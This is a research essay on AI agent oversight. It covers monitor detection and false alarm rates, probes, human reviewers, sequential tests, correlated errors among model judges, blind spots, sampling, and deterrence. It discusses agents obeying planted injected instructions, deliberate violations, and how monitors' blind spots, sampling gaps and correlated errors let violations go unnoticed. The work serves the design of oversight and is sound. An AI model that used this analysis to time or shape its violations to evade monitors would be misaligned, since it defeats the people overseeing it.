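Supervisors could have scored well by recognising the weaker agents' style, because every failing run came from one of three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 good runs came from a stronger one. To test this, Canale and Soulis added six successful runs by the weaker agents. Supervisors intervened on 8% of the weaker agents' good runs and 18% of the stronger agent's, the opposite of what relying on style would produce. A remaining problem is that Canale and Soulis kept only runs that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded when replayed,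 which excluded 40 of the 143 candidates. Real work includes borderline runs, which are presumably harder to judge.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe takes very little extra compute to run. Developers usually summarise a probe's quality by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), the ranking measure mentioned earlier. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless action, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

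In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) asked whether a good AUC leads to a usable alarm. He limited false alarms to 5% or 10%, used a separate set of harmless cases to find a threshold that would meet the limit with 95% confidence, and then applied that threshold once to new cases. Two of his four settings involve agents. The other two involve detecting whether a request is high-stakes and whether a model is about to refuse a request.

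| What the monitor predicts | AUC | 5% budget: *t* / actual *f* | 10% budget: *t* / actual *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes (probe plus text classifier) | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| A model will refuse (probe plus text classifier) | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions (final activation) | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| The same (average activation) | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
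| A web agent will fail its task (final activation) | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

The test in the fourth row had 82 tasks. An agent that had just read an attacker's instructions attempted each task ten times, and it obeyed them at least once on 38 of the tasks. A probe with an AUC of 0.922 across the attempts caught none of the 38 at the 5% budget.

Two invented monitors show how this can happen. The first scores 8% of harmless actions above every violation and the other 92% of harmless actions below every violation. Its AUC is 0.92, but it catches no violations unless the overseer accepts a false alarm rate of at least 8%. The second scores 84% of violations above every harmless action and can't distinguish the other 16% from harmless actions. Its AUC is also 0.92 (0.84 plus half of 0.16), but it catches 84% of violations with no false alarms. AUC averages the share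 of violations caught over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, while most overseers of agents can use only rates up to about 1%.

The monitor with the higher AUC can be the worse one. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false alarm rates, its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell. This retraining isn't a reliable way to improve a monitor, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results and a version for the 5% budget made detection worse.

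In the third row, the threshold was meant to keep false alarms under 10%, but the actual rate was 18.7%, or 14 of the 75 tasks with at least one safe attempt. If the tasks used to set the threshold had been like those in the test, a rate at least that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%. So *f* measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another, even with the same agent and probe.

Gao doesn't conclude that probes are useless. Adding the probe to a text classifier raised detection on the high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget. His test with planted instructions was also small, because the agent obeyed in only 38 tasks and he had set a minimum of 40.

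### Human reviewers

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had an average refusal rate of 13.6%, but it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, but ordinary users refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests, nearly all of which are probably harmless. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, their *t*/*f* was roughly 4.5, a little below that of the invented monitor B. The comparison is rough because the testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own at risk. People can be more demanding when the decision seems to matter. For example, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

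More careful review helps, but less than reviewers think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the check. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

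Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They noticed four more but failed to repair them, so they detected about 45% in total. The results don't include a false alarm rate, which would measure how often participants suspected correct code.

Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Participants then saw their results, but their confidence was hardly lower in the second round. Yet the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An overseer would therefore learn very little about which reviews to trust by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better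 guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the automatic check, but often not the kind that would reliably expose an error. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the error in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant.

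Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Vigilance may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since only six people contributed to the 1-in-11 figure.

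Neither experiment tested experts who had strong reasons to look for problems. The auditors of AI research described earlier are closer to that case. They flagged 55% of sabotaged assignments and 35% of honest ones.

### How uncertain these figures are

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless actions. If its true false alarm rate is *f*, the probability of that result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest *f* for which this probability is at least 5% is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero false alarms in 100 actions is therefore compatible with a rate of about 3%. Gao solves the same formula for *n* to find how many harmless cases a developer needs before any threshold can meet a given limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence.

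| False alarm rate to certify | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single false alarm raises the last figure to about 47,000. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases. Gao found no valid threshold for his web agent because it had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for either budget. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions put auto mode's *f* between about 0.3% and 0.5%, if one treats them as independent. Even if a monitor had raised no false alarms on those 10,000 actions, one could have concluded only that its *f* was below 0.03%. The 25 good runs in *ReplayRCA* give a much less precise estimate, because one false alarm in 25 is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 20%.

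The detection rate is harder to estimate because real violations are scarce. A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. To estimate a detection rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 250 violations. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, finding that many means examining 2.5 million actions, including those the monitor did not flag. With monitor A, only about one unflagged action in 50,000 is a missed violation, so reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions would find almost no violations.

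Developers avoid this problem by using violations that somebody noticed or by writing their own, and both can make *t* look better than it is. Anthropic's 52 cases were either refused by an employee at the time or flagged by someone afterwards, so they don't include violations too subtle for anyone to notice. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower range for the miss rate, roughly 4% to 7%, but it doesn't overlap with the range for real overstepping.

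Errors in the labels matter most when the false alarm rate, *f*, is small. If a share *q* of the actions labelled harmless are really violations, and the monitor catches a share *t* of violations, the measured false alarm rate is (1 − *q*)*f* + *qt*. With *q* at one in 10,000 and *t* at 80%, the mislabelled actions add 0.008 percentage points, nearly as much as a false alarm rate of 0.01%. When the rate is that low, a developer has to inspect each alarm by hand to see whether it was false. Disagreement about what counts as a violation has a bigger effect on *t*. Trębacz and colleagues report that their monitor refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. The figure falls to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that the monitor rated most of the actions it let through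 as not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

Labels can also change which monitor looks best. Canale and Soulis scored models' after-the-event diagnoses of failed runs in two ways. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth of 13 when scored on whether the correction worked, but first when scored on whether it picked the same step as most other models.

Violations made up 56% of the actions in the test by Ji and colleagues, and 71% of the runs in *ReplayRCA* were failures. Such high shares affect people more than a program that judges each action separately, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one, so its 39% figure probably overstates how well reviewers would do when they might see one bad action in thousands.

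### What rates to assume

For a language model that checks a coding agent's commands, the evidence supports a detection rate (*t*) of roughly 70% to 95% and a false alarm rate (*f*) of 0.3% to 1% of the actions it examines. Monitor A, at 80% and 1%, is a slightly pessimistic example of this group. The higher detection rates come from synthetic or flagrant violations, and the lower ones from real overstepping. On tasks where the user's permission is unclear, *t* may fall to 20% to 30% and *f* may rise to the same level, although this is based on one test of one monitor.

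There is little evidence on how well probes work on agents, and it is discouraging. Probes caught at most 11% of violations when they raised no false alarms, and around half when they raised false alarms on about a fifth of safe cases. People approving a stream of commands catch perhaps 5% to 17% of dangerous ones and refuse around 3% of safe ones. Careful reviewers with time to investigate catch 40% to 55%, and the only false alarm rate available for them is 35%.

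No monitor in these tests came close to a false alarm rate of 0.008%, which monitor A would need for half its alarms to be real when one action in 10,000 is a violation. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions, the largest harmless sample with a published size, but that sample would have been too small to demonstrate such a low rate even if auto mode had achieved it.

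## How far can more observations make up for a weak monitor?

An overseer rarely has to judge an agent on a single alarm. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, and a monitor too weak to show whether one command is a violation may still show, over many commands, whether the agent is misbehaving. The simplest case, with behaviour and accuracy fixed as before, is an agent that violates either on every action or on none. For example, a faulty configuration might make an agent leak a password with every command.

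### Combining verdicts

The likelihood ratio *L* is the probability of the monitor's verdicts if the agent always violates, divided by their probability if it never does. For one alarm this is *t*/*f*, or 80 for monitor A and 5 for monitor B. For one silence it is (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), about 0.20 for A and 0.56 for B. If the monitor's errors on different actions are independent, the ratios multiply, so *n* verdicts that include *k* alarms give

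*L* = (*t*/*f*)ᵏ × [(1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The odds that the agent is a violator rise by this factor. Five alarms in ten observations from B give an *L* of about 165, twice that of a single alarm from A.

The overseer then needs a rule for when to accuse the agent. Any rule can accuse a compliant agent or miss a violating one. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that accusing when *L* passes a threshold misses no more violators than any other rule with the same or a lower chance of a false accusation. Here *L* depends only on the number of alarms, so the overseer just has to count them. If the overseer accepts at most a 0.1% chance of accusing a compliant agent, monitor B performs as follows.

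| Observations from B | Alarms needed to accuse | Chance of missing an agent that always violates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 62% |
| 20 | 8 | 13% |
| 30 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 40 | 12 | 0.3% |

With A, two alarms in five observations are enough, and the chance of a miss is 0.7%.

Both kinds of error fall exponentially as observations accumulate. To see why, suppose the overseer accuses whenever *L* is at least 1. For a compliant agent, the average of √*L* after one observation is

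*c* = √(*tf*) + √((1 − *t*)(1 − *f*))

which is below 1 unless *t* = *f*. Averages of independent quantities multiply, so after *n* observations the average of √*L* is *c*ⁿ. A quantity that is never negative and averages *c*ⁿ can reach 1 with probability at most *c*ⁿ, so this is a limit on the chance of a false accusation. The same argument with 1/√*L* gives the same limit on the chance of missing a violator. *c* is about 0.53 for A and 0.89 for B. Ten more observations therefore divide the limit by about 500 with A and by 3 with B.

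### Average evidence per observation

Products are awkward to average, so statisticians work with the logarithm of *L*, which adds up across observations. The average amount that one observation adds when the agent really is violating is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

KL = *t* ln(*t*/*f*) + (1 − *t*) ln[(1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*)]

The KL for A is 0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60, or about 3.19. For B it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51. A monitor that flags violations and harmless actions equally often has a KL of zero, so observations from it are useless no matter how many there are.

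KL determines how quickly an overseer can reach a conclusion. An overseer who fixes the number of observations in advance wastes some of them, because the evidence is often overwhelming before the last one. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, avoids this waste. The overseer starts with *L* = 1, updates it after each verdict, and accuses the agent as soon as *L* reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of ever accusing a compliant agent. With α = 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000.

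The threshold works because *L* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the agent is a violator. If the agent complies, an alarm occurs with probability *f* and multiplies the money by *t*/*f*, while silence occurs with probability 1 − *f* and multiplies it by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). The average multiplier is *t* + (1 − *t*) = 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000. The overseer can therefore check the evidence after every action without raising the risk of a false accusation above α.

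Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a general limit on how fast such tests can be. If the observations are independent and the test is certain to catch a violator eventually, then

average number of observations before detection ≥ ln(1/α)/KL

The logarithm of *L* must reach ln(1/α), and each observation raises it by KL on average. With α = 0.1%, ln(1/α) is 6.9, so the bound is about 2 observations for A and 14 for B. Wald's test comes close to this bound. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, note that the evidence arrives in jumps and so usually overshoots the threshold. Allowing for this, the test needs an average of about 2.6 observations for A and 15 for B.

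The same formula applies to the measured error rates given earlier.

| Monitor | *t* | *f* | KL | Lower bound on observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's rates | 83% | 0.4% | 4.13 | 1.7 |
| Monitor A | 80% | 1% | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Monitor B | 50% | 10% | 0.51 | 13.5 |
| Paid testers approving commands | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.11 | 65 |
| Auditors of AI research | 55% | 35% | 0.08 | 84 |
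| Auto mode, unclear permission | 19.0% | 19.8% | 0.0002 | 34,000 |

The number in the last row is calculated from a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the true number might be far lower, or infinite. Even so, the first and last rows describe the same product applied to different kinds of violation.

Being stricter about false accusations requires few extra observations by comparison. Cutting α from 0.1% to 0.01% adds less than one observation to A's bound and about four and a half to B's. Detecting an agent that misbehaves only some of the time takes far more. If it commits a violation in one action out of ten, A's bound rises from 2 to 58, and an agent that times rare violations with the monitor in mind may be even harder to detect.

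### What the overseer has to know in advance

Wald's test uses *t* and *f*, but the overseer has only estimates of both. Not knowing *t* is the smaller problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) handles it by running the test for many possible rates of safety failures at once and averaging the values of *L*. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the guarantee still holds. With 20 candidate rates, the average is never less than a twentieth of the best candidate's *L*. The overseer therefore needs at most ln 20, or about 3, extra units of evidence, which takes roughly six more observations from B if one candidate matches B's true rate.

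Underestimating *f* is more serious because it makes the bets favourable to the gambler. If A's false alarm rate on this agent's work is really 5% instead of 1%, the chance of falsely accusing a compliant agent rises to about 0.9%, nine times the limit. Underestimates happen, as with Gao's probe for planted instructions. The remedy is to assume a pessimistic *f* from the start. Running A's test with *f* set to 5% raises the bound only from 2.2 observations to 3.6.

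The basic test also assumes that the agent has been violating from the first observation. If an agent complies for 100 actions and then starts violating, the silences will have driven *L* so close to zero that the test would take a very long time to recover. The usual fix is to reset *L* to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But this in effect restarts the test repeatedly, and each restart risks a false accusation. The guarantee becomes an average of at least 1/α observations between false accusations. At α = 0.1% and 100,000 actions a day, that could mean 100 false accusations a day. To guarantee an average of at least a year between them, the overseer needs a threshold of 36.5 million. Because the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, reaching it takes about 5 or 6 observations after the change with A and about 34 with B.

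### When ten verdicts count as two

So far each verdict has been independent of the others, given what the agent did. An overseer who has several monitors check the same action, or one monitor check many similar actions, can't assume that. The correlation ρ between two monitors' errors is 0 if an error by one says nothing about an error by the other, and 1 if they always err together. If every pair among *n* verdicts has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

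*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. Ten verdicts with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of verdicts counts as more than two.

Correlation between errors can affect an alarm much more than this suggests. Suppose two monitors with A's error rates both flag an action. If their errors are independent, both flag 64% of violations and 0.01% of harmless actions, so *L* is 6,400. At a base rate of one violation in 10,000 actions, 39% of these double alarms would be real. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both flag 72% of violations but 0.5% of harmless actions. The second monitor then adds very little, because *L* is only about 143 and 1.4% of double alarms are real, compared with 0.8% of single alarms.

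### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Published measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes, and that better models share more of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

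In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the higher bands, even after an adjustment for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Models can share mistakes because some questions are hard or some wrong answers are tempting, but the study found that difficulty explained little of the trend. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the judged models. A monitor might therefore approve an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one.

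Later work measured correlation among models used as judges, which is closer to monitoring. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these shared errors could reflect ambiguous sentences on which the human majority was not clearly right, but restricting the comparison to items where at least 80% of people agreed raised the effective number of judges only to 2.7.

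In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Ten judges built from five smaller models were much less accurate, and their errors were less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a figure similar to Kohli's for a panel that checked labels on online shopping products.

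| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product-label panel (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five smaller models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

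Evidence is mixed on whether combining models from different companies lowers the correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found almost no difference, and the three most correlated pairs in his panel each combined models from different companies. Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation more. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, errors by a leading model and a smaller one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the majority verdict of the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the weaker judges added errors as well as independence. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes how much the average verdict varies and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

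None of these panels was looking for violations by an agent, and a monitor's misses may be correlated differently from its false alarms. Still, the limited evidence from monitors is consistent with the panel results. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that combining different monitors helps less as the individual monitors improve. Zanolini (2026) writes in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors reading the same document can fail together if the document is wrong, so an overseer should count sources of evidence instead of votes.

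### Blind spots

Running one monitor several times on the same action removes only the random part of its error. Suppose 15% of violations are of a kind A never recognises, and it catches each of the others with probability 94%, so it misses 20% overall. If the overseer runs A three times and acts on any alarm, the detection rate rises from 80% to 85%, and more runs cannot raise it further. The false alarm rate may rise to 3%. If all of A's misses were random, three runs would catch over 99% of violations.

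For language models, the random part of the error seems to be small. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and changed the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in a model's output. The nine judges were always equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point. Adding the second copy to a panel helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge.

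Blind spots also make the calculation for repeated violations unreliable. A detection rate of 80% could mean that A catches every kind of violation 80% of the time. An agent that violated ten times would then have only a 1 in 10 million chance of setting off no alarm. But it could also mean that A always catches four kinds of violation out of five and never catches the fifth, so an agent could commit the fifth kind any number of times without setting off an alarm. Developers can't tell these cases apart unless their test set contains several examples of each kind, and their readers can't if the developers report only one overall rate.

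A monitor can make the same mistake many times while checking a coding agent. If auto mode's monitor misreads a remark by the user as permission to delete branches, it will probably let every deletion in that session through. If it overlooks the user's request to delete ten branches, it may raise ten false alarms, which Wald's test would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Actions that auto mode exempts from checking add no evidence, however many there are.

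The guarantee against false accusation doesn't require verdicts to be fully independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* shows that it holds if, on each action by a compliant agent, the chance of an alarm stays at or below the assumed *f* whatever has happened so far. The ten mistaken alarms break this condition, because after the first one the second is almost certain. An overseer can reduce this problem by treating a whole session, or a group of related commands, as one observation. If verdicts within a session have a correlation of even 0.1, a hundred of them count as only about nine independent ones, so ten short sessions give the overseer more evidence than one long session with the same number of actions.

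A more ambitious solution is to learn from past runs which alarms tend to occur together. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that score each step of an agent's work. It trains a simple classifier on labelled runs to estimate *L* from the entire sequence of scores so far, instead of multiplying separate ratios. It then records the highest value of *L* in each of a second set of successful runs and sets a threshold that few such runs would exceed. This limits false alarms per run no matter how the scores depend on each other, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the computation. However, certifying a strict limit takes a lot of data. The minimum number of successful runs follows the same formula as Gao's, so a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000.

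### Harm that cannot be undone

For this agent, each observation is also a violation, so an average of 15 observations before detection means an average of 15 violations. In Harris and colleagues' model, the overseer stops the agent once the test rejects the idea that it is behaving as intended, and the agent keeps whatever it gained until then. Its expected total gain is the gain per action times the expected number of actions, and expected harm can be calculated the same way. An agent that always violates will commit at least 2.2 violations on average before an overseer with A stops it, and at least 13.5 with B.

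The overseer can undo small, reversible harms afterwards. But only observations made before an irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can help prevent it. Suppose the agent commits some lesser violations first, and the overseer uses Wald's test with α = 0.1% and stops the agent as soon as *L* reaches 1,000.

| Lesser violations before the irreversible one | Chance that A's verdicts stop the agent in time | Chance that B's do |
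|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 0% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The first row is zero because even an alarm from A multiplies *L* by only 80. When the first violation is also the irreversible one, accumulating observations gives no protection, because the overseer has no earlier evidence of a violation. Earlier good behaviour doesn't help, because the agent would have looked the same whether or not it was going to commit a violation. The only defence is for the monitor to examine the violating action before it runs and block it, which succeeds with probability *t*.

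An overseer facing irreversible harm could accept a higher rate of false accusations. With α = 5%, the chance that B's verdicts stop the agent after five lesser violations rises from 3% to 53%. The higher rate might be reasonable if stopping the agent only means a person reviews its work, but not if it means shutting down a service. A single alarm can also justify a mild response, such as blocking one command, while the accumulated evidence determines whether the agent keeps its permissions. An alarm is no use as an observation until somebody reads it, so delay matters too.

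### Checking only a sample

When an overseer can't check every action, checking a random share *s* of them reduces the probability of detecting any one violation from *t* to *st*, and the false alarm rate per action from *f* to *sf*. With A and *s* = 10%, the overseer detects 8% of violations and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless actions. Each alarm is as informative as before, because the ratio *t*/*f* hasn't changed.

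Unchecked actions add no evidence, so if the monitor checks a fraction *s* of actions, the average evidence per action is *s* × KL. The overseer needs the same number of checks to reach a conclusion, but the agent takes 1/*s* times as many actions before then. When the monitor checks 10% of actions, the bound rises to about 22 actions for A and 135 for B. Recording which actions were checked also helps, because an overseer who sees only the alarms can't tell whether an action without an alarm was checked. Without that record, the bound for A rises from 22 to 25 actions.

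Sampling therefore suits an agent whose violations are frequent and individually minor. If only a tenth of actions are checked, the chance of detecting a single irreversible violation is a tenth of what it would be if all were checked. If the overseer can recognise in advance which actions would be irreversible, it makes sense to check all of those and sample the rest. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 daily actions are irreversible and the overseer can run 10,000 checks a day. Checking all 2,000 keeps A's detection rate on them at 80%, and the remaining 8,000 checks detect 6.5% of violations among the other actions, compared with 8% if all 10,000 checks were spread randomly across all actions.

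The overseer can also adjust the sampling rate as results come in. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) shows that a guarantee like Wald's still holds when an auditor chooses each test based on earlier results and stops at any time. An overseer using A could check 10% of actions until the first alarm and then check every action. For an agent that always violates, this cuts the average time to detection from about 26 actions to 14. If the alarm was false, three checks in a row without an alarm bring *L* back below 1, and the overseer can return to sampling.

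## How large a temptation can an imperfect monitor deter?

So far, the agent has behaved the same way whatever the monitor did. Now suppose it decides whether to commit a violation by weighing the gain *g* from the violation against the loss *L* that follows any alarm. Here *L* again means this loss, not the likelihood ratio. The monitor's error rates stay fixed.

A violation brings the agent *g* and sets off an alarm with probability *t*, so it is worth *g* − *tL* on average. Compliance brings no gain and still sets off an alarm with probability *f*, so it is worth −*fL*. The agent therefore complies only if

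*g* ≤ (*t* − *f*)*L*

Monitor A deters gains of up to 0.79*L* and monitor B gains of up to 0.40*L*.

The reasoning goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which applied the economics of choice to criminal law. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In his formula only offenders risk punishment, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, would comply if *g* ≤ *tL*. The −*f* term was added later. According to *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014), Harris added wrongful convictions to the model in 1970, and Png was the first to show, in 1986, that they weaken deterrence. A one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate weakens deterrence as much as the same rise in the false-alarm rate, because misses make violating more attractive by the same amount that false alarms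 make complying less attractive.

The base rate does not appear in the inequality, so false alarms hurt deterrence much less than they hurt detection. In the earlier example, half of A's alarms would be real if its false alarm rate were cut from 1% to 0.008%. The same cut would raise the largest gain that A deters only from 0.79*L* to 0.80*L*.

Applying the inequality to the error rates measured earlier requires assuming that those rates would hold for an agent deciding whether to commit a violation.

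| Monitor | *t* − *f* | Loss needed to deter a gain of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's rates | 0.83 | 1.2*g* |
| Monitor A | 0.79 | 1.3*g* |
| Monitor B | 0.40 | 2.5*g* |
| Auditors of AI research | 0.20 | 5*g* |
| Paid testers approving commands (*f* assumed) | 0.11 | 9.4*g* |
| Auto mode, unclear permission | −0.01 | no loss is enough |

In the last row a harsher penalty would fall equally on violations and harmless actions.

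An overseer who can adjust the threshold and wants the most deterrence from a given *L* should maximise *t* − *f*. On the bell-curve assumption, A's best threshold for this gives *t* = 94% and *f* = 5.7%, which deters gains of up to 0.89*L*. This threshold would be a strange choice for detection, because with 100,000 actions a day and 10 violations, it would catch between one and two more violations but raise about 4,700 more false alarms. Courts may face the same conflict. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries does not minimise expected mistakes, but may well give people the strongest incentive to behave. It interprets the higher standard in civil-law countries as a compromise between incentives and avoiding error.

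### Evidence from a theft game

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the inequality on students in Milan. A participant with €10 could steal another €10 from a stranger. Any alarm, correct or false, cost the participant €10, but a thief kept the stolen money. With no errors, *t* − *f* was 1, and stealing paid the same as honesty. In the other conditions, *t* − *f* was 0.5, so stealing paid €5 more on average.

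In the first experiment, 48 students made the choice repeatedly under different error rates. With no errors, 29% stole. The share rose to 81% when half of thefts went unpunished, 86% when half of honest participants were fined, and 77% when both error rates were 25%. Both kinds of error greatly weakened deterrence, though some people stayed honest even when theft was profitable.

False alarms led to slightly more theft than misses did, and a second experiment made the difference clearer. Among 144 new students who each decided once, 75% stole when the errors were misses and 92% when they were false alarms. Rizzolli and Stanca had predicted this for risk-averse people, meaning people for whom each extra euro matters less than the one before. A fine takes an honest participant from €10 to nothing, but takes a thief only from €20 to €10, so it hurts the honest one more. When the experimenters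 changed the starting amounts to equalise this effect, the difference between the two kinds of error disappeared. Resentment at unjust punishment therefore doesn't seem to have mattered much.

The inequality overstates how much one kind of false alarm reduces deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Lando's 2006 objection that punishing the wrong person for a real crime need not weaken deterrence. If an agent might lose its permissions because another program deleted a branch, it faces that risk whether or not it commits a violation itself. The risk adds about equally to *t* and *f* and roughly cancels out. False alarms do reduce deterrence when the compliant action itself triggers them or when the agent could have avoided them by committing a violation.

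### What compliance costs the agent

Even when deterrence works, a compliant agent suffers false alarms. Its expected loss per action is *fL*, and *L* must be at least *g*/(*t* − *f*), so the expected loss is at least

*fg*/(*t* − *f*) = *g*/(*t*/*f* − 1)

The minimum burden on a compliant agent is about 0.013*g* per action for A and 0.25*g* for B. Over 100 actions that each offer a gain of *g*, a fully compliant agent loses about 1.3*g* under A and 25*g* under B. The burden depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, which also measures how informative an alarm is. The largest gain that the monitor can deter depends on the difference *t* − *f*. Moving A's threshold to maximise *t* − *f* would increase the minimum burden fivefold, to 0.064*g*.

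The burden matters to the overseer because the agent may avoid useful work that tends to set off false alarms. For example, an agent that loses permissions whenever the monitor flags a deletion has a reason not to delete old branches, even when the user wants it to.

Some overseers can't impose a loss and can only withhold a reward. Let *c* now be what compliance costs the agent, for instance the effort of checking which branches the user meant. The overseer pays a bonus *b* if there is no alarm. Compliance earns (1 − *f*)*b* − *c* on average and violation earns (1 − *t*)*b*, so the agent complies only if

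*b* ≥ *c*/(*t* − *f*)

The smallest sufficient bonus is 1.27*c* with A and 2.5*c* with B. After subtracting the cost of complying, the agent keeps an average of

(1 − *f*)*c*/(*t* − *f*) − *c* = *c*(1 − *t*)/(*t* − *f*)

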